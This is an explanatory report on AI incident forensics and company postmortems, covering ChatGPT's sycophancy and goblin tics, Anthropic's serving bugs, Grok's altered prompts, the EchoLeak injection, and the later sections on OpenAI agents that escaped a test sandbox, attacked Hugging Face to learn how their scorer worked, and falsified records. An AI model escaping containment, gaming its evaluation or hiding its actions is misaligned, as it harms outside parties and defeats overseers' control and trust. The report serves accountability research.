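# Investigating AI incidents after the people who built the model have left

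## What an investigator needs in order to explain a model's behaviour

Investigating an AI incident means finding out what an AI system did and why. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted against the intent of its developer or user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the OECD's narrower definition, which requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment and classes near misses as "hazards". The broader definition used here also covers cases like the 44 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented in May 2026. In those cases, AI agents (models with tools that let them act, such as a browser or a payment account) broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging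 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Investigations of AI incidents often start late because a fault can go unnoticed for months. In the meantime, the company may replace the model, delete its logs and lose the staff who built it. Forensic readiness is the ability to supply evidence for an investigation because someone prepared for it before anything went wrong.

### Why the code does not explain the behaviour

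An ordinary program follows its source code. If a shop's software wrongly refunds a ninety-day-old purchase, an engineer can find the line of code that compares the purchase date with the return limit and see the mistake. The version history usually shows who made the faulty edit and when. It helps if that person still works there, but the engineer can explain the mistake without them.

A language model runs on code too, but the code explains very little of its behaviour. The code describes how to turn text into numbers, combine those numbers with the model's weights, and turn the result into the next fragment of text. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learned in training rather than ones a person wrote by hand. The model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model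 produces many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after this process. Because their weights differ, two checkpoints can run on identical code and still treat the same customer differently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, long aimed at a complete account of those mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has since turned to work that can help with safety immediately or within about eighteen months, partly because of a growing need for forensic investigation of what models have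 already done. For now, an investigator has to infer the reason for a behaviour from traces and experiments, much as an air-accident investigator does.

### Trigger and root cause

A trigger is whatever set the behaviour off, such as a sentence in a prompt, a changed setting or a web page the agent opened. The root cause is what made the model respond to the trigger in that way. When the fault is in the model itself, the root cause comes from something the model learned in training. Removing the trigger stops the behaviour in that case, but the learned tendency stays in the weights, and another trigger may bring it out.

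OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless change in ChatGPT's behaviour. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A few months later, staff and users saw a bigger jump with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where in its traffic the word appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The personality was set through a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's input, and these included an instruction to use playful language.

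Investigators who stopped there would have blamed the prompt. OpenAI's staff went on to compare answers that the model had produced to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. They then tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the Nerdy prompt was present, so the habit had spread beyond the condition that OpenAI had rewarded. It had also got into the fine-tuning data (examples for a further, shorter round of training) of a later model, GPT-5.5.

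OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the root cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool. The explanation is persuasive, though it rests mainly on correlations. Training the same model again without the reward and counting how often it mentioned goblins would be a firmer test, but the post reports no such run. OpenAI could find this explanation only because it still had its production traffic, the outputs and rewards from training, the fine-tuning data, and employees who knew what these records were.

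Some incidents have no root cause in the weights. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors are standing features of the agent: its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. Contextual factors are specific to the incident, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that failed or a page with hostile text in it. Cognitive errors, as they call them, are visible slips in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking an input or misjudging what it means, and they result from the other two groups. Different causes can look the same from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, treat telling them apart as the central difficulty for anyone who can see only inputs and outputs. They also remind investigators that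 there may have been no attack and that the model may have worked as built.

### The five kinds of evidence

To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it consists of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the event | Transcripts and logs from the time | What happened? |
| A runnable copy of the model | The weights of the exact version, and the means to run them | Does it happen again, and what makes it stop? |
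| The software and settings around the model | System prompt, scaffolding, tools, stored documents, runtime settings | What reached the model, and what could it do? |
| The training history | Data, rewards, earlier checkpoints, notes of changes | Where did the tendency come from? |
| People who can interpret the other four | Those who built, ran or changed the system | What do the files mean, and why is the system built this way? |

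A transcript is the stored record of one model run, with its inputs, outputs and tool use. If the company keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, the transcript includes that too. Ezell and colleagues show why this record matters with the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the filters had missed the email, but not whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The distinction matters for choosing safeguards. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue, in a 2026 post on the company's Alignment Science blog, that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards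 from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

An investigator can look for an answer in the model's chain of thought, which sometimes contains an open plan to cheat. But the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the action, so the same Anthropic researchers treat it with caution. It may also be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

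With a runnable copy of the model, an investigator can attempt a re-enactment, which means running the model again in a copy of the original situation to see whether it repeats the behaviour. They can then change one thing at a time, such as deleting a suspicious email or restoring an earlier prompt. One repeat proves little, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the investigator has to run each variant many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other things that can alter a replay, including the inference settings, the state of the tools and of any document store, and updates by the provider. The investigator also needs to be sure that they have the right model. A provider may update or retire a model between the incident and the inquiry without telling anyone, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no established way to prove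 which version produced a given output.

An investigator needs the software surrounding the model to re-enact the incident, and also because a fault in that software may be the whole explanation. Unlike the model, this software is ordinary code that the investigator can read, provided that somebody kept the version that was running at the time.

OpenAI used training history to trace the behaviour from the Nerdy prompt to the Nerdy reward. METR asks for this kind of access in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 2026). According to The Decoder's summary, outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough inquiries, METR would add ablations, which here means removing part of the training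 data to see whether the behaviour changes. Some methods can trace a behaviour to particular training examples without retraining, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the results are indicators, not proof.

Investigators can easily overlook interviews when they list digital evidence. Someone with a perfectly preserved copy of a reward function may still not know why anyone chose it, or whether the team ever used it.

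### A worked example: the refund agent

In this invented case, a retailer runs a support agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and can pay refunds. The retailer's own team built the agent by fine-tuning an outside provider's model on past customer conversations. In March the agent pays several hundred refunds on purchases well past the return limit. Nobody notices until an accountant goes through the year's figures in December. By then the team has left, the provider has retired the model and the logs have been deleted. Each log was kept for 30 days, which is also the default retention period that Ezell and colleagues give for Anthropic's stored inputs and outputs, so the last of the March conversations disappeared on 30 April.

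Several explanations fit the accountant's figures. The order-lookup tool may have been overloaded and failed to return purchase dates, so the agent approved the claims without them. Ezell and colleagues use a similar example, a support agent that falls back on generic advice when it cannot reach the order history. Somebody may have added a line to the system prompt about keeping customers happy. Customers may have shared wording that the agent treated as an instruction. Or the fine-tuning may have rewarded high satisfaction ratings, which refunds tend to bring, so that the agent was inclined to overpay from the start.

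In early April, while everything was still in place, an investigator could have worked through these in order. The transcripts would have shown whether the purchase dates had reached the model and what the customers had typed. Comparing the old and new system prompts would have shown any edit. Re-enacting the conversations with the date restored, or with the earlier prompt, would have shown which change stopped the refunds. If none had, the investigator could have looked next at the rewards from fine-tuning, and the team could have said where they were.

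Without the transcripts, the investigator cannot tell what customers typed or whether all the refunds had the same cause. Customers may have shared a particular wording, but its effect is almost impossible to test because nobody has it. The model still runs, so the investigator can invent some late claims and count how many it pays. This shows the model's general tendency to pay late claims, which may or may not explain the refunds in March.

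Next, suppose the March software is missing because the retailer has overwritten the system prompt and replaced the lookup tool. The model pays 2 late claims in every 100 when tested on its own. With the March prompt it might have paid 2 or 60, and the investigator has no way to find out.

Once the provider retires the model, the retailer can no longer run any experiments on it. The retailer can submit its invented claims to the successor model, but a refusal is not evidence about the old model, and if the successor pays the claims, it may do so for a different reason.

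Losing the training history causes problems later, when the retailer replaces the agent. If the old agent learned to overpay from satisfaction ratings, and the retailer fine-tuned the new agent on the same ratings, the new agent probably overpays too. Nobody can check whether the ratings were the cause without the training data and the rewards. The retailer never had all of this history, because the provider trained the underlying model.

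The departed team could have filled some of these gaps. For example, a surviving folder might hold three reward files and two system prompts, with no note of which were in use in March. A former engineer might know at a glance, and might also remember that the lookup tool kept failing that spring. With the team gone too, the retailer is left with its payment ledger, which shows the number, dates and amounts of the refunds. It can set a hard limit on refunds in ordinary code, which will stem the financial losses whatever the cause was, but it cannot tell whether the new agent has the same fault as the old one.

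Investigators more often have some of the evidence than none of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs, prompts and its document store. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm was systematic, but not whether it came from the model or from its inputs. The confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own judgement, and they say that nobody has yet tested their scheme across real investigations.

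### Forensic readiness

The idea of preparing for an inquiry comes from computer security. The two aims in Tan's *Forensic Readiness* (2001) are to make the evidence from an incident as useful as possible and the investigation as cheap as possible. Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) built both aims into a planning procedure for businesses.

Tan became concerned with cost after helping to judge a contest in which 13 participants each analysed disk images from the same compromised computer. The intruders had spent about two hours on it, but participants took an average of 40 billable hours to work out what the intruders had done, with a range from a few hours to more than 80. Tan estimated that one good lead, such as the time of an alarm, could cut an 80-hour search in half. He warned that anything not logged is lost, and most of his advice was about logs. He recommended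 collecting them on a separate machine, where an intruder cannot alter them, and keeping the clocks synchronised.

Some of the evidence in AI incidents disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it goes. Among the first to go is the full text given to the model for a particular request, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. It is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody had set the system to save it. Weights and training data are among the most stable evidence, but they usually stay with the developer. The company that first notices the harm therefore tends to have the short-lived evidence, if it saved any, and to depend on somebody else for the evidence most likely to explain the cause.

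Tan recommended keeping logs for as long as possible to help investigators, but pointed out that an opponent in court could use them against the company that kept them. Tan thought the right retention period might be seven years, two weeks or no time at all, depending on the law and how much of that risk the company would accept.

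## Company postmortems of faults in live chatbots

An investigation is most likely to succeed when the fault is only days or weeks old and the people who built the system still work at the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) were all in that position in 2025, when their public chatbots began to misbehave. Each company published a postmortem, which is a written account of what failed, why, and what will change.

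Software companies also write postmortems for their own staff, and many try to keep them blameless. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large online services, tells writers to look for causes and to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The reason is that staff who expect punishment keep problems to themselves. On the blog Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy lists what engineers should be able to recount without fear, including what they did and when, what they expected to happen and what they had assumed. A server log may show what they did, but often only the engineers know what they expected and assumed, and blamelessness is partly a way to get them to share this while they still remember it.

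### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday and Friday, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

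OpenAI could quickly reverse the change that made GPT-4o sycophantic because it still had the old model, but explaining the fault was harder. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), came out on 29 April and attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but he compared the second account, published three days later, to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

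That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the fault to a combination of changes. The company had tested several adjustments separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial, so it combined them in one update. One adjustment added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was one of several rewards used to score each answer, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the button data favoured agreeable answers. The memory feature made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

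OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and the evidence in the post supports nothing firmer. The obvious experiment would be to retrain the combined update several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure each version's sycophancy, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Its release process also had no sycophancy test when it launched the update, so it had no earlier scores to check for the rise.

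The account is more convincing on why OpenAI released the update. Its automated tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and so had an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. The doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each model before launch. Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about changes in tone and style. None explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

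OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease, and it went with the test results. It later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault, because users tend to approve of a model that flatters them. The thumbs-up data had the same weakness. User approval had probably helped cause the fault, and OpenAI was partly relying on it to check the update.

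OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes included too little about what had changed. Release notes may be the only record available to people outside OpenAI who later try to work out which version a user was talking to.

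### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In the ChatGPT case, training had changed the model itself. In August 2025, faults in the software that ran Anthropic's models made them worse, although their weights had not changed. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own code. It sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

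Some users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three separate bugs.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

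Those percentages understate how many people noticed, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Other platforms were affected much less, with the misrouted share peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached the last platform by 18 September.

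The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in the middle of an English answer, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. When Claude writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software keeps the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of usually 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one at random. This requires ranking the tokens, which is difficult because the model is spread across dozens of chips. In December 2024, engineers found that on TPUs the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the ranking when the temperature (the setting that controls randomness)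 was zero, and they added a workaround.

Anthropic's engineers later traced the fault to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the operations to 32 bits to speed them up. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch and removed an earlier workaround, because its engineers believed they had fixed the root cause.

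The workaround had been hiding another fault. The software ranked tokens with approximate top-k, a faster but inexact method that gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Without the workaround, these errors reached users.

Engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after finding matching user reports. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations ran before and after it or whether a debugging tool was switched on. The engineers eventually reduced the fault to a short piece of code, which gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the compiler engineers who had developed the approximate method.

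Such a fault is very hard to investigate years later. An investigator who ran the exact weights and prompt from an archive might find nothing wrong, because the error also depended on the chip, the compiler and the other work the server was doing at the time.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

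### How privacy controls slowed the search

Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. They had to rely heavily on what users sent in or described in public.

The privacy controls probably hindered some parts of the search more than others. An engineer can count misrouted requests from a record of which server handled each one, but finding a stray Thai word in an English answer requires a person or a program to read the answer. Anthropic gives detailed percentages for the routing bug but none for the other two. It does not attribute this gap to privacy, and there may be other reasons, such as the difficulty of recognising a slightly worse answer even when one can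 read it.

Automated checks can reveal some of what privacy controls hide. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and promised tools that would let engineers work on users' reports while preserving privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button. These reports are valuable, but they come from people who noticed a problem and chose to complain, so they exclude subtly wrong answers that users trusted.

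Privacy also limits what a postmortem can preserve. Google keeps anything that might identify a user out of its postmortems, even internal ones, so a later reader may find a description of a bad answer but not the answer itself. By then, privacy law may have required the company to delete the original answer.

### xAI and the changed instructions

xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system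 prompt at about 3:15 that morning.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. IT-Online reports that it also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. But the company did not say who had made the edit or how they had avoided review, and VentureBeat found its statement "far from precise" on both the culprit and the technical details. xAI presumably had some record of the edit, since it could date it so closely, and such records often show whose account was used.

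xAI had handled an earlier incident in a way that would not encourage anyone to come forward. In February, users had spotted a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. In another post, he said that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin did not name the person, but colleagues could probably guess.

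The July failure was worse, with Grok posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and began investigating. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

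xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three lines, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts earlier in the same thread.

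xAI had good conditions for this re-enactment because the model, the instructions and the original posts were all available. The result is plausible, but xAI did not report how often Grok produced such replies with and without each line. The experiment could also identify only the trigger, not why the model praised Hitler when told to match a user's tone. Musk put some of the blame on the model. In a post of 12 July, reproduced in Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Testing his claim would have required examining the training data or comparing Grok with other models given the same three lines.

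The failure also showed that a published prompt is a complete record of a model's instructions only if no other code can add to them. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that a recent change to Grok's instructions told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That line was an obvious possible cause, but xAI blamed three other lines for the failure.

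xAI did not explain why the retired instructions were still in its code, or how the update got through review. It said that it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", which means restructuring it. That may well have been a sensible repair, but unless xAI kept a copy of the system as it stood on 7 July, nobody can repeat the experiment.

### Two postmortems from 2026

The account of ChatGPT's goblins is the clearest postmortem so far to trace a trait to a training signal. It compares stored training outputs and their rewards, which the sycophancy post does not do. Goblins were also easier to trace because a program can count mentions of them, whereas identifying sycophancy takes judgement.

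Even so, the search depended on somebody noticing the odd words. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "gremlin" had also risen, by 52%, but did not think the pattern especially alarming at the time. A later search of the training data for GPT-5.5 identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI published its explanation only after users had found the instruction in Codex against mentioning goblins, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

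Anthropic had another difficult search in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again describes three overlapping changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a feature that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the feature cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to keep its answers short, and ablations later linked that line to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

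Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Too few staff were using the same version as the public. Two unrelated experiments also made a memory bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause, although they had all the code and had written it only weeks before. If small differences between versions can hide a bug from the people who wrote the code, a later investigator will need the exact public version, with its experimental settings.

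### What the companies chose to publish

Each company decided what to include in its postmortem, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its account of the Claude Code problems documented the causes "in full". InfoQ (2026) describes a user's workaround that improved Claude Code's output, which is some independent evidence that the length limit was to blame. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem also includes code that reproduces the ranking fault, so an outside engineer with the right chips could test that finding. OpenAI's sycophancy post and xAI's explanations contain nothing comparable.

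A company's account can also change as it learns more or decides to say more. In a status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from 29 August. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed that the share of affected requests had peaked at 16% and that the bug had affected 30% of Claude Code users. OpenAI has not said how much more sycophantic the April update was than the previous version, or who decided to launch it.

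Most of the technical findings rest on records, such as dates of changes, server assignments, old code and stored rewards. An investigator from outside the company could have used these just as well, provided that somebody had kept them and the investigator could find them. Learning the reasons behind decisions can require asking the people who made them. Anthropic published the code for its December workaround, but only the engineers could explain that they had removed it because they believed the problem was solved.

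The unease of OpenAI's testers is the most easily lost evidence in any of these cases. OpenAI does not say whether anyone wrote it down before the launch. If nobody did, and the testers had since left, an investigator would have found good evaluation scores and a favourable A/B test, and might reasonably have concluded that there had been no warning.

Good records may become more useful as AI models improve. During the Claude Code investigation, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code change that had introduced the memory bug. The change had already passed several human and automated reviews. When also given the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

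## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

The companies whose chatbots had failed wrote the postmortems themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate a far more serious failure. The researchers started about two weeks after it ended and could question people at the company who knew the systems involved. Few investigations will have better conditions, so anything they could not find out would probably be even harder to learn years later.

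The failure happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, to see the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got round both restrictions from 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages, and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials and private data. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release,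 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI made that connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's online account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. So the two companies knew who was responsible within a week of the disclosure. It took longer to establish why the break-in happened, and part of the explanation is still missing.

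### What METR asked for and what it got

METR published its general proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July and agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months but said a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. METR carried out the narrower kind at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

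| METR's general proposal | What the team got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
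| Ablations of the training data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed.

The difficulty of the tasks probably contributed to the agents' cheating. In OpenAI's own evaluations, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat. This is the part of the explanation that least implicates OpenAI's training.

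The agreement left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later break-in to parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which became known on 19 July. The team could therefore establish what had triggered the attack but could not look for the root cause.

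### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how their scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, as early accounts had said. Many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible and had worked out what answer they would need to submit. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the answer by the wrong route.

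To test this impression, the team had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 and the solutions or past attempts as the main motive for roughly 30. The team had no time to check these labels in detail, and they think the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

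The check that the agents feared did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test never had a scorer read the transcripts, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the answer. The transcripts show only what the agents believed, so an investigator needs the test's settings, or somebody who remembers them, to learn that the agents were wrong.

### Gaps in the transcripts

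The investigators had about 80 transcripts on their first visit, and OpenAI later added about 200 more. OpenAI's staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and traced 25%.

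For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. It estimates that the final set covers a bit over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some of the rest disappeared when an agent's working environment reset itself and wiped the most recent part of the transcript. An unknown number of other transcripts stop too early.

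The larger set changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been, and they didn't learn until the third that agents had falsified some records. If somebody had archived the first 285 transcripts and deleted the rest, a later investigator might have mistaken them for a record of the whole incident. METR's team could measure the gap in the transcripts only because it could compare them with the message board.

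The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only the approximate start and end of each run, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the rest with the time and computing power available. The investigators built a timeline from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had internet access that OpenAI had not meant to give them.

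To test the method, the team hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring times. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The method is least reliable at the beginning and end of a transcript, and wherever an agent rarely saw the time. Following Tan's 2001 advice on clocks would have made this work unnecessary.

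The biggest gap is the period before 6 July. Agents had taken over an earlier package server in late June and overloaded it on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it two days later. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the switch erased the messages on the old board. It gave them one transcript from before the switch, belonging to the agent it believed was the first to gain administrator access, and assured them they were missing no critical steps.

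Yet OpenAI's own report states that staff took the old server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. It also quotes a message an agent wrote on 12 May and dates other events in May and June to the minute. Both accounts could be true if the new server started empty while OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. In that case, at least some of the old messages may still exist, and the outside investigators did not see them.

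### Records that the agents falsified

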